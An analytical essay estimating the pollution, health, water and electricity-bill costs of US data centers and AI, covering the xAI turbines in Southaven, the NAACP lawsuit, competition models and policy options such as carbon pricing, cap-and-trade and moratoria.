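*Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) estimates that the electricity used by American data centers caused $24.6 billion of damage in 2025. Muller began with records of about 2,800 data centers, including the power each one's equipment could draw and its overhead for cooling and other needs. He assumed they ran at 55% of capacity on average, which gives about 250 TWh, or 5% to 6% of American generation. He then multiplied each site's use by the average emissions of the power plants in its region.

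Greenhouse gases account for about $20 billion of the damage. Muller valued each tonne of carbon dioxide at $190, an estimate of the total harm it will do over the coming decades. The other $4.6 billion comes from air pollution, mainly fine particles that people breathe in. A model of the atmosphere estimates how far the pollution from power plants spreads and how many early deaths it causes.

Muller valued each of those deaths at about $10 million, a figure based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, $4.6 billion corresponds to roughly 450 deaths a year.

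Data centers cause about $98 of damage per megawatt-hour of electricity they use, compared with an average commercial electricity price of $134. In six of the ten states where they cause the most damage, the damage per megawatt-hour exceeds the price. Some data centers would pay more than twice as much for electricity if they had to cover the damage.

The total is sensitive to a few assumptions:

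| Assumption | Damage in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Muller's main estimate | $24.6 billion |
| Carbon dioxide costs $50 a tonne instead of $190 | $9.9 billion |
| Particles are deadlier, as another major health study found | $30.7 billion |
| Data centers run at 75% of capacity instead of 55% | $33.6 billion |

Even Muller's highest figure covers only deaths from pollution caused by generating electricity. It excludes pollution from building the data centers, making the chips and testing backup generators, as well as illness, noise and water use. It also omits gas plants that developers build on their own sites, because a regional grid average doesn't include them. That omission is growing, and the IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants may power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States.

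Using average emissions could make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose a region gets half its power from nuclear plants and half from gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes per MWh, so the average is 0.2 tonnes. If the nuclear plants already run all the time, a new data center's power comes from burning more gas, and the true figure is 0.4. If the data center's owner pays for new solar farms, the true figure could be below the average. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand*, emphasize that data centers' large, steady demand changes which power plants run, an effect that a regional average can't show.

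### Why the health estimates differ

Scientists at the University of California, Riverside and the California Institute of Technology reached a higher figure for health alone. They estimated that air pollution related to data centers could cost $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion a year by 2028, according to News From The States. If development is rapid, the pollution would contribute to about 1,300 early deaths and 600,000 asthma cases.

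Much of the difference from Muller's $4.6 billion could come from growth and from one assumption about how deadly particles are. Muller estimated that planned data centers would add 85% to the damage. If air pollution damage grew by the same proportion, it would reach $8.5 billion, still below the other study's range. But when Muller assumed that particles are deadlier, the estimate of air pollution damage in 2025 rose to about $10.7 billion. Adding 85% to that gives almost $20 billion, near the top of the range.

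Estimates for backup generators are weaker. Data centers keep diesel generators for power cuts and run them regularly to test them. A 2024 paper by Han and colleagues put the health cost of Virginia's generators at $220 million to $300 million a year. Masley disputes that estimate in *A crash course on US air pollution*, though he accepts that some data centers cause real local air pollution. He points out that the two Virginia counties with the most data centers collect about $1.2 billion a year in local taxes from them, so the estimate implies that the health cost of backup power alone cancels out about a fifth of that benefit.

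This cost estimate depends heavily on how much the generators run. Han and colleagues assumed that the generators emit a tenth of what their permits allow. If the true figure were a hundredth, the cost would fall to between $22 million and $30 million.

People who live close to data centers tend to breathe dirtier air, according to *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution*, from the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), a network of researchers. EDGI found no statistically significant national link between pollution and low-income communities within a mile of these sites, but those communities tended to have more nitrogen dioxide and diesel soot than other parts of their states. This doesn't prove the data centers caused the pollution, since companies often build them near highways and industry.

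Most of the damage in Muller's study occurs much farther away. Particles can travel hundreds of miles, so the largest losses are in big cities such as Houston, Dallas and Chicago, where many people breathe slightly dirtier air. The harm from greenhouse gases is spread across the world and falls mostly on future generations. A town that bans data centers may therefore avoid the noise but lose the tax revenue and still be exposed to most of the pollution.

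### Household electricity bills

A new data center can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its grid and power plants and sells 10 TWh, so it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. A data center then adds 2 TWh of demand. If the utility has enough spare capacity, it can spread the same $1 billion over 12 TWh and charge 8.3 cents. If it needs new equipment, the charge stays at 10 cents if the equipment adds $200 million a year to its costs, and rises to 11.7 cents if it adds $400 million.

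The example assumes that the data center uses as much power as the utility planned for. The IEA warns that data centers often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first and fill up gradually. If this one used only 1 TWh after the utility had spent the $400 million, everyone would pay 12.7 cents.

Evidence from the United States is mixed on whether data centers raise electricity prices. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., pays power plants to be available in future years. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost for 2025–26 to data centers, including some not yet built. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where electricity demand grew between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases than other states.

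These findings are compatible because many grids had spare capacity for most of the period the Berkeley study covers, while PJM was running short by the time of its auction. PJM also pays every plant the same price, so when data centers raise the price, households pay more even for the capacity they already needed.

Much of that $9.3 billion is a transfer from customers to the owners of power plants. The transfer hurts households but, unlike illness, it isn't a loss to society as a whole, so we can't simply add the $9.3 billion to Muller's $24.6 billion.

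### Water, noise and discarded equipment

Many data centers cool their equipment by evaporating water, which usually takes less electricity than cooling the air mechanically. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that American data centers consumed about 66 billion liters directly in 2023, and that the power plants supplying them consumed almost 800 billion. Google's own operations consumed about 31 billion liters in 2024.

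Data centers' direct water use is small nationally, and Masley considers worries about their water use overblown. America's public water systems supply the 66 billion liters that data centers use directly in a year in about 11 hours. But water is expensive to move, so low national use doesn't help a dry town where a data center becomes one of the largest users. A company can do much more harm by using a million liters in Arizona than in Ohio, and annual company totals don't show where the water was used.

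Noise is an even more local problem. Cooling fans run day and night, and people nearby may also hear generators or gas turbines. The sound level falls by about six decibels each time the distance from a small source doubles, so a few hundred meters can make a large difference. Muller lists noise among the reasons residents oppose data centers but doesn't estimate its cost.

Researchers estimated in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024 that generative AI could produce 1.2 million to 5 million tonnes of electronic waste in total between 2020 and 2030. The world produced about 62 million tonnes in 2022 alone, so AI's average annual contribution would be less than 1% of that amount. The harm depends on what happens to the equipment. Careless recycling can expose workers to toxic metals, while reuse delays the waste and reduces the need for mining.

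### How much belongs to the capability race?

Most of the damage from data centers in 2025 came from uses other than frontier AI. Muller found that 121 cryptocurrency mines caused a quarter of it, or about $6 billion. He attributed $3.7 billion to AI, assuming that AI used 15% of data centers' electricity. If frontier developers used half of AI's electricity, their share of the damage was about $1.9 billion.

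The 15% may be too low. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million of Nvidia's H100s were running at the end of 2025. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of capacity powered the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the world's AI chips would need about 18 gigawatts. Running at full power for a year, they would use 157 TWh, almost a third of what all data centers used in 2025. Actual use in 2025 was lower, because the world's AI compute roughly tripled during the year and few sites run at full power all the time.

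The five developers with the most compute had less than half of those chips, so they would use at most about 78 TWh a year. This is about 16% of data centers' electricity and less than 0.3% of the world's. If all of this electricity were used in the United States and caused Muller's average damage per megawatt-hour, the damage would be just under $8 billion a year.

If the other four also use about half of their compute for research and development, as OpenAI does, the search for more capable models was causing roughly $1 billion to $4 billion of damage a year in the United States at the end of 2025. This estimate covers only the kinds of harm that Muller counted.

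Google's and Meta's computing is the hardest to divide between building general AI and other uses. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include other AI developers. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half of its own to choose posts and advertisements. Instagram's recommendations would use a lot of electricity even if Meta had no interest in building general AI.

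Frontier developers' share is rising, however. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share was 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Estimates for 2025 are therefore a poor guide to frontier developers' share of the harm in 2030.

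### What outsiders get in return

Muller compared AI's $3.7 billion of damage with possible gains in productivity. The damage would equal 2.4% of the gain if AI raised American output by 0.5%, and about 12% if it raised output by only 0.1%. Unless AI's economic benefits turned out to be very small, they would exceed the damage even if AI's true share of it were several times as large.

The damage often falls on people other than those who benefit. California produces 37% of the data-processing industry's output, while its data centers cause 2% of the damage. Virginia's data centers cause almost 18% of the damage and contribute less than 3% of the output. In North Dakota, the damage is more than five times the industry's output. These comparisons are imperfect, because an office in California may earn its income from servers in Virginia, and Virginia also gets tax revenue from the data centers.

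AI could also reduce emissions. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, about 3% of the energy that the world's consumers use, if companies overcame the obstacles to adopting them. This is almost four times the electricity that the agency expects all data centers to use in 2030. (The comparison flatters AI somewhat, because a power plant burning gas or coal uses two or three units of fuel for each unit of electricity.)

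AI's energy savings are much less certain than its electricity use. Data centers will use power whether or not factories adopt energy-saving software, and cheaper production may lead people to buy more. The IEA estimates that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which could cancel out all of the savings.

Few of these savings seem to require a frontier model. The IEA's examples include detecting faults in electrical transformers, getting more capacity out of existing power lines, and adjusting industrial processes to use less energy. A program that predicts when a transformer will fail needs good records from similar transformers, but it doesn't need general abilities like writing or mathematics. Energy companies told the IEA that their greatest obstacle was a lack of digital skills, and they also struggle with scattered data and worries about security.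 We would expect them to have mentioned better models if they needed them.

Frontier models could still help in less direct ways. A coding agent might let a small utility build software it couldn't otherwise afford, which would reduce the shortage of skills. A more capable model might help researchers find a better battery, a benefit that the IEA's estimate of well-documented uses wouldn't include. But a developer can't fairly count the emissions saved by today's specialized programs as an offset for training its next frontier model, because most of those savings would be available without that model.

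## Does competition make the environmental cost higher or lower?

Competition can raise the environmental cost of AI by rushing developers into using whatever power they can get first, which is often gas. It can also lower that cost, because pressure to cut prices leads developers to look for more efficient chips and models, although customers may respond to lower prices by using more AI.

### Why speed beats clean power

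Waiting for clean power is expensive because most of the money in an AI data center goes into equipment that soon becomes outdated. Of Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion for a one-gigawatt site, about $27 billion pays for computing equipment. If the equipment lasts five years (an assumption), each month that it stands idle wastes

$27 billion / 60 = $450 million

Suppose the developer could start a month earlier by paying $50 more for each megawatt-hour. Running the site for that month would cost an extra

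1,000 megawatts × 720 hours × $50 = $36 million

Sitting idle therefore costs more than 12 times as much as the extra $50 for power. Paying that extra for the full five years would cost the developer less than five months of waiting.

Making the developer pay for its pollution might not change this decision. At Muller's average damage of $98 per megawatt-hour, the charge would add about $71 million for the month, bringing the total to $107 million. The developer would have a reason to choose cleaner generators but would still want to start early.

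Idle equipment is costly to any owner, including a monopolist. So is lost income. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, cites an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview that AI data centers can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. For a one-gigawatt site, that is $830 million to $1 billion a month. (We can't add this to the $450 million, because the income is what pays for the equipment.)

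A developer with rivals also risks losing its lead if it delays. In the earlier contest for a $300 billion prize, a delay that reduced a developer's chance of winning by one percentage point would cost it $3 billion in expected winnings, as much as leaving its equipment idle for six or seven months. Nobody has measured how much a month's delay changes a developer's chances, but executives who expect the winner to gain a permanent advantage will not want to risk one.

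Competition may also be why developers get chips before they have the power to run them. A monopolist could time its chip orders to match the completion of a solar farm or grid connection, but a developer whose rivals are buying scarce chips has reason to take them as soon as it can and look for power afterwards.

### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

SpaceXAI's data centers near Memphis, Tennessee, are the clearest case of a developer choosing speed. The company, then called xAI, began building Colossus 1 in South Memphis in the spring of 2024. Wittenberg (2025) reported in *‘How come I can’t breathe?’* that a year later the company was using 35 gas turbines there without pollution controls or Clean Air Act permits. University of Tennessee researchers analyzed satellite data for TIME and found that average levels of nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs, had risen by 3%, but peak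 levels immediately around the site had risen by 79%.

For Colossus 2, also in Memphis, the company put its turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. State regulators told it in July 2025 that the turbines didn't need permits because they were on trailers and each would stay less than 12 months. The company started with 18 turbines and had 69 a year later, with a capacity of about 1.8 gigawatts.

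In March 2026 Mississippi approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines. Its turbines must use selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. But construction has run late, and only 14 of the 69 temporary turbines had SCR in late July, according to Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*.

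*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang et al., 2026) compared satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide from 2026 with those from the same days and hours in the two previous years. From April to July, nitrogen dioxide within five kilometers of the turbines was about 50% higher than in those years, after allowing for changes in the surrounding area. This was the most unusual increase at any of 656 American urban locations since 2020. The increase grew as the company added turbines, and it extended downwind. Two nearby power plants emitted far too little to explain it.

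About 116,000 people live in the pollution hotspot, two-thirds of them in Tennessee, although Mississippi authorized the turbines. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, which they value at $49 million. The estimate nearly doubles if they use a newer study of how deadly fine particles are. The estimate leaves out ozone, childhood asthma and the particles that the turbines emit directly.

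The amount of pollution is uncertain. Qiang and colleagues calculated from the types of turbine and their operating time that the site emitted 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. Gauld and colleagues used satellite data and got 870 kilograms an hour, about 19 times what they would expect the permanent plant to emit under its permit. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, the higher figure would mean about 18 deaths a year.

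Gauld and colleagues multiplied their raw results by 1.78 because their method had read too low at seven power plants with monitors. Without that correction, their estimate would still be more than twice the other one. But gas deliveries to the site suggest 181 to 309 kilograms an hour in late summer, which supports the lower estimate. The temporary turbines have no continuous monitors, so neither estimate can be checked against continuous measurements.

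The company could have avoided most of this pollution without giving up gas. Qiang and colleagues estimate that turbines without SCR emit about 0.46 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, compared with 0.18 for extra power from the regional grid and 0.04 for turbines with SCR. SCR on new turbines would prevent damage worth about 1.5 times its cost over 30 years, but less than its cost over one temporary stay. Mississippi's exemption depends only on how long a turbine stays in one place, although the owner can move it to another site and keep using it for decades.

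### The lawsuit

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026, when the site had at least 27 turbines. The following month it asked the court to stop the turbines while the case continued. In October, Judge Debra Brown refused the Justice Department's request to dismiss the case (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). The department then filed a claim asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

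On October 30, Judge Brown also refused the company's own request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She accepted that the state had told the company otherwise, but said this did not bind the court. The ruling lets the case continue and does not decide what penalty, if any, the company must pay.

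The law allows penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a violation, the maximum would be about $100 million a month. Those turbines could generate 495 megawatts, and leaving that much data center capacity idle would waste more than $200 million a month. Even the largest penalty might therefore have cost the company less than waiting.

The grid couldn't supply Colossus 2 as quickly as xAI wanted, and the company's hurry probably came partly from a wish to catch up with its main rivals, which had started years earlier. But Costa Samaras, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Gaffney that AI companies build as fast as possible because they lose potential revenue each day they are not online. A monopolist would also lose revenue by waiting. SpaceX's large leases to Anthropic also suggest that it wants income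 from its chips as well as a better model of its own.

The case is stronger evidence that competition affects timing than that it requires dirty turbines. Mississippi's exemption let the company start without pollution controls. Under the same competitive pressure, a different state ruling could have made it install selective catalytic reduction (SCR).

### Gas, coal and climate targets elsewhere

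Other developers are also turning to gas. Qiang and colleagues cite figures showing that the planned capacity of American gas plants that would power data centers directly nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 gigawatts. Nearly half of the proposed equipment would pollute more per megawatt-hour than a combined-cycle plant, which uses its exhaust heat to generate extra power. The IEA forecasts at most 27 gigawatts by 2030, so much of this capacity may never operate.

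This boom is weaker evidence of competition than the Memphis case, because a grid connection can take years and a single company building as much as all the developers combined would face the same wait. On-site power can also protect other customers from the cost of expanding the grid, an argument Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, used to defend the Southaven site.

Delayed coal closures are mainly evidence of growing electricity demand rather than of competition between developers. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) cites reports that utilities facing sudden demand run their coal and gas plants harder and postpone planned closures. A utility has the same reason to do this whether the demand comes from one developer or five. Competition matters only if it makes demand rise too quickly for the utility to build cleaner capacity.

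Even a temporary delay in closing a coal plant has a lasting effect, because the developer can't undo the extra emissions by switching to clean power later. A one-gigawatt coal plant that runs at 60% of capacity emits roughly five million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so closing it two years late adds about ten million tonnes, minus whatever its replacement would have emitted.

The advocacy group Public Citizen blames competition for technology companies' retreat from their climate promises. Anthony and Buerk argue in *How Big Tech’s AI Competition is Harming Our Planet* that if companies released AI products more slowly, customers could have the same products while clean power caught up.

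Microsoft promised in 2020 to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, but its emissions had instead risen 29% above their 2020 level, according to its 2024 sustainability report. Most of the increase came from its supply chain, including the steel, concrete and chips in new data centers. Google's emissions in 2023 were 48% above their 2019 level. Google had called its operations carbon neutral on the basis of paying for emission cuts elsewhere. It stopped making that claim and said it would focus on reducing its own emissions.

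These numbers show that growth outpaced the companies' plans. Evidence that the companies rejected cleaner options to save time would point to competition, but total emissions don't provide it. Microsoft's concrete would have caused the same emissions if Microsoft had built the same data centers with no rivals.

### The race with China

The US government defends the Southaven turbines as part of a race between countries. According to Gizmodo, the Justice Department argued in June 2026 that the NAACP "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" by trying to shut off power for AI that the military uses. It also cited an order from President Trump telling federal agencies to prioritize AI innovation and security, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) quotes a Pentagon official,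 Cameron Stanley, as saying that hindering improvements to SpaceXAI's Grok models would impair the military's ability to "keep pace with adversaries".

This argument supports having frontier AI but doesn't justify running turbines without SCR. Stanley also told the court that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work, so the military had three others. Losing one of four suppliers could still matter, especially if the others restricted military use.

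Fear of falling behind China in AI can support quite different federal energy policies. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*, and Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and the gas, coal and nuclear equipment that powers them. His order revoked one that President Biden had signed in January, which also aimed to keep the United States ahead in AI but required developers building on federal land to provide enough new clean power to match their needs.

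The administration has also used emergency powers to keep old plants open. In April 2025, Trump cited demand from AI data centers in an order on grid reliability. The next month, the Energy Department ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, about a week before it was due to close, and renewed the order in August and November. In a July 2025 report, the department warned that failing to power enough data centers to win the "AI arms race" could leave rival countries in control of digital infrastructure.

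Michigan's attorney general and environmental groups challenged the Campbell orders, arguing that the region had enough power without the plant. Other critics object to the idea of a race. *A Sustainable AI Race* (Roachell, 2025) argues that the United States and China share resource limits but treat them as separate problems, and that their rivalry risks becoming a race to the bottom.

Supporters of faster permits can reply that American restraint would achieve little if China kept building. But China also added more than 350 gigawatts of solar and wind capacity in 2024, so the United States could match its speed without relying on coal. The need for power at night is the best reason to keep some gas, but it doesn't justify leaving out the pollution controls.

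### A model in which competition can help

Gui and Dai's paper, which first appeared in March 2026 and which they have since revised, examines when more clean power makes AI cleaner. In their model, a developer chooses a level of capability, x, between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best that current methods can achieve. The value that customers pay for and the energy that the developer needs are

value = θx^λ

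energy = kx^(1+α)

θ is the value of a frontier model and k is the energy it needs. The exponents λ and 1 + α set how quickly value and energy rise with capability. A government first decides how much clean energy to make available. Clean energy is cheaper but limited, so the developer uses it first and buys fossil energy for the rest. It chooses the capability that gives the greatest profit, meaning value minus the cost of energy.

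If λ is at least 1 + α, value rises at least as fast as energy use, which Gui and Dai call market-led scaling. If λ is smaller, energy use rises faster than value, which they call resource-led scaling.

Suppose a frontier model is worth $8 billion and needs 100 TWh. Clean power costs $50 per megawatt-hour, fossil power costs $100, and α is 1, so a model with half the capability needs a quarter of the energy. The table shows what the developer does when λ is 3 and when it is 1.

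| Clean power available | Electricity used, market-led (λ = 3) | Electricity used, resource-led (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 16 TWh, all fossil |
| 30 TWh | None | 30 TWh, all clean |
| 50 TWh | 100 TWh, half fossil | 50 TWh, all clean |
| 80 TWh | 100 TWh, one-fifth fossil | 64 TWh, all clean |

In the market-led case, increasing clean power from 30 to 50 TWh raises fossil use from zero to 50 TWh. The cheaper power makes a frontier model profitable, and the developer then buys fossil power to supply the rest of the energy the model needs. In the resource-led case, the same increase adds no fossil use, because the developer stops when extra capability would no longer cover its energy cost.

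Gui and Dai also assume that AI helps people adapt to climate change, for example by improving weather forecasts, so the government has more reason to support frontier AI as climate damage grows. Under market-led scaling, it may do so even though some of the power comes from fossil fuels. Gui and Dai call this an "adaptation trap".

They estimate α at 1.467, so scaling is market-led if λ is at least 2.467. Their estimates of λ are 3.46 for the United States, 3.19 for China and 1.98 for the European Union, each based on only three yearly observations. The American result is fairly robust, but other methods can reverse the Chinese and European ones. The American version of the model also predicts that clean-power contracts would cover only 0.6% of AI's electricity, far less than large American developers already buy.

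Gui and Dai add a second developer, and the two choose their capabilities and then their prices. Each sells to only part of the market and must keep its price low enough to stop customers from choosing the other. Revenue therefore rises more slowly with capability, which makes energy costs matter more.

Their pricing formulas imply that a rival whose product is half as valuable reduces the leader's revenue to about 65% of what a monopolist would earn. In the market-led example, suppose that a frontier model would bring a monopolist $12 billion instead of $8 billion. Running it entirely on fossil power costs $10 billion, so the monopolist would do it. With the rival in the market, the leader would earn only about $7.8 billion and would need cheaper, clean power to make a profit. But if the model would bring a monopolist $20 billion, the leader would still earn $13 billion and could afford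 to use fossil power alone. (These sums take the rival's product as given.)

Gui and Dai find the same pattern when both developers choose freely. In a mid-sized market, competition can lead at least one developer to run entirely on clean power. In a large market, both still burn fossil fuel, and in a small one, only one developer can survive.

With their American numbers and one assumed level of climate damage, both developers burn fossil fuel once θ exceeds $170.5 billion. They think this is plausible because American AI investment reached about $286 billion in 2025. But if rivalry has pushed investment up, it is a poor measure of what AI is worth to customers. The results on competition come from numerical experiments, not a proof. If only one developer runs on clean power, total emissions are not necessarily lower than a monopolist's.

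The conclusion differs from that of contest models such as the BIS one because the reward is different. In a contest, a few winners take most of the revenue, so spending slightly more can bring in much more revenue. In Gui and Dai's model, the weaker developer keeps some customers and its low price limits what the leader can charge, which makes extra capability less profitable. Price competition between today's chatbots fits Gui and Dai's model better, but executives' fear that a rival will gain a lasting lead fits a contest, so developers may face both kinds of competition at once.

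Gui and Dai's model also has only one period, so nobody in it can gain by starting earlier. It therefore leaves out the main reason for the turbines in Southaven, which was to avoid delay. Competition could make developers more careful about how much energy they use over several years and still make them less willing to wait a year for clean power.

### Efficiency and the rebound effect

Price competition gives developers a reason to use electricity more efficiently. A monopolist would also like to cut its costs, but it could keep more of the savings as profit. Competition also lowers prices by reducing the premium that Roodman and Bye think a leading developer charges at first. These price cuts save no electricity and probably increase its use by attracting more customers.

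Real efficiency gains can increase electricity use too, through the rebound effect. If efficiency improves by a factor of g and prices fall in proportion, total electricity use changes by a factor of

g^(e − 1)

where e is the elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly use responds to price. Suppose efficiency improves tenfold. If e is 0.5, electricity use falls by about two-thirds. If e is 1, it stays the same, and if e is 1.5, it roughly triples.

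The IEA's figures suggest that demand for AI responds strongly to lower prices. AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 despite the tenfold fall in energy per task. If that improvement applied to all their work, they did about 15 times as much. Lower prices alone would explain this if e were about 1.2. But people also used AI more because it could do more, and some companies would have adopted it at the old price, so the true elasticity may be lower.

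In most other industries, the rebound is smaller. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner concluded in a 2016 review, *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, that the evidence did not support claims that the rebound cancels out all the savings. But their evidence comes largely from products such as cars and household appliances, and people have limited time to drive. AI agents can work all night and start other agents, so it is less clear what would limit their use.

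The same improvement can also have opposite effects on different developers. Suppose better chips halve the energy needed for a frontier model in the market-led example where that model is worth $8 billion. A developer with 50 TWh of clean power stops using fossil power. But a developer with no clean power, which previously built nothing, now finds a frontier model profitable and uses 50 TWh of fossil power. The theoretical model may understate the rebound because it caps capability at 1, however cheap energy becomes.

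For now, capacity is short, so increased use probably offsets nearly all the electricity that efficiency saves at existing sites. Microsoft still has more demand than it can supply, so if its models became twice as efficient, it could serve more customers with the same power. Efficiency would save electricity mainly if it led companies to cancel or postpone new data centers. So far, the largest companies have raised their spending forecasts instead.

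## What would make developers slow down or pay for the harm?

Governments could charge developers for the harm their data centers cause, or they could limit the pace of AI research. A charge makes every chip more expensive to run, but developers can still build as much as they can pay for. Under a limit on pace, extra chips no longer help a developer finish sooner, though it may still be free to pollute.

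### What a carbon price would add

A one-gigawatt site uses 720,000 megawatt-hours of electricity in a 30-day month. If the power comes from an efficient gas plant that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the site's emissions are 288,000 tonnes. A carbon price would therefore add

at $100 a tonne: 288,000 × $100 = $29 million a month

at $200 a tonne: 288,000 × $200 = $58 million a month

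The higher price is close to the $190 a tonne that Muller used to value the damage. Simple gas turbines burn more fuel for the same power, so their operators would pay perhaps a third more.

Neither price is high enough to make a developer leave its chips idle, which wastes about $450 million a month at a site this size. The carbon price would have to reach about $1,560 a tonne for waiting to be cheaper. But the developer would pay the charge for as long as the site burns gas. At $200 a tonne, the total over five years would be $3.5 billion, as much as the developer would lose by leaving the equipment idle for nearly eight months. That would give the developer a good reason to switch when clean power became available.

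A carbon price would not have fixed the worst problem in Southaven, because the equipment missing there removes nitrogen oxides, not carbon dioxide. A government needs a separate charge on nitrogen oxides or a permit rule to address that problem.

The effect on the race would be modest. The $3.5 billion adds about 8% to the $41 billion cost of building the site. In the simple contest, where five developers spend $240 billion competing for a $300 billion prize, making compute 8% more expensive reduces the amount they buy by slightly less than 8%. They still spend $240 billion in total, but almost $20 billion of it goes to the government.

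The charge doesn't reduce these developers' profits, because each still has a one-in-five chance of winning and spends the same total as before. Even a tax that doubled the price of compute would leave their profits unchanged, while halving the compute they bought and raising $120 billion. This result holds only if every rival pays the tax and the prize is fixed. If only one country imposed the tax, developers there would lose ground to those elsewhere. If more compute made AI more useful, the tax would also leave customers with less useful AI.

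Bornstein and Bedi (2026) note in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that the European Union, China, South Korea and California already have carbon markets, though they give many companies free allowances. The United States has no national carbon price, and neither Tennessee nor Mississippi has a state one.

Bornstein and Bedi also discuss a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers' electricity, which would cost a one-gigawatt site about $37 million a month. They object that it would tax clean and polluting power at the same rate and would encourage companies to move. The tax would encourage efficiency but give developers no reason to choose wind over gas.

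### A cap on computing for customers

In a cap-and-trade system, a government hands out a limited number of allowances to pollute, and companies that need fewer can sell the rest. Bornstein and Bedi propose a version in which the allowances cover the electricity that large AI companies use for inference. Each company would receive

allowances = its computing × benchmark × adjustment

The benchmark is the power the government thinks a given amount of computing should need. The adjustment could favor companies that use clean energy, for example. Companies could save unused allowances for later years, and those that exceeded their allowances would pay a heavy penalty.

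Suppose two companies do the same amount of computing, and each gets allowances for the 100 megawatts it would need at the benchmark efficiency. The more efficient one needs only 80 megawatts, so it can sell 20 megawatts of allowances to the other, which needs 120. Both have a reason to save power, because the first could then sell more allowances and the second could buy fewer.

But the allowances grow with each company's computing, so if both companies doubled their computing, the government would eventually give them twice as many. The formula therefore rewards efficiency but doesn't really cap the total. If computing tripled each year, as the world's AI compute roughly did in 2025, the government would have to cut the benchmark by two-thirds a year just to keep electricity use constant.

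Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company in their model would do less computing under the system, because using an allowance means giving up the chance to sell it. In one numerical example, computing falls by 29% when an allowance costs as much as the computing itself. The proof assumes a fixed number of allowances, but a company that does more computing this year would earn more of them later. It also leaves out rivals, so it can't show what happens when a company fears losing customers by cutting back.

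The larger limitation is that the cap excludes training. Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on all AI computing would be unrealistic and harm research. But research takes about half of OpenAI's compute, and rivalry is most likely to cause waste there. A cap on inference alone would make research cheaper relative to inference. Regulators would also have to decide how to count the inference that developers do during reinforcement learning.

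### Electricity tariffs and the ratepayer pledge

Utilities can make data centers pay for the grid equipment they request, whether or not they use it. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator approved a tariff that does this for AEP Ohio, which serves the Columbus area. New data centers above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. AEP Ohio said that data centers' requests for power then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

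Much of that drop probably came from speculative projects, since companies often ask several utilities for power and build at only one site. Losing those projects still protects other customers. In the earlier example of a data center that used only half the power it had asked for, other customers paid 12.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. A minimum payment of 85% would cut that to 12 cents. If the data center paid for all its new equipment, other customers would keep paying 10 cents.

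In March 2026, several of the largest technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to pay for the power plants and grid connections that their data centers need, so that households wouldn't have to. The pledge is voluntary, and it addresses electricity bills more than pollution. It fully protects households only if companies add new supply. If a company instead buys the output of an existing plant, it pays its own bill but leaves less power for others, which can raise prices for everyone.

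Charging developers only for the grid could increase pollution, because a developer can avoid the charge by running gas turbines on its own site. A grid charge would work better alongside a charge for emissions. Neither charge would do much to slow a developer that can afford to pay, and a clear price for a grid connection might help it get power sooner.

### Moratoria and the November votes

A moratorium stops new data centers from opening in one place, and companies often respond by building somewhere else. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and resumed in 2022. In the meantime, developers moved across the border to Johor in Malaysia, which became one of the region's fastest-growing data center markets. Companies can avoid local bans in the United States the same way.

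Data centers became a national issue in the November 2026 elections. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and some newly elected Democrats called afterwards for a national moratorium. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, lost about $1.8 trillion in value after votes on data centers. The fall was part of a worldwide sell-off, so the votes were probably not the only cause.

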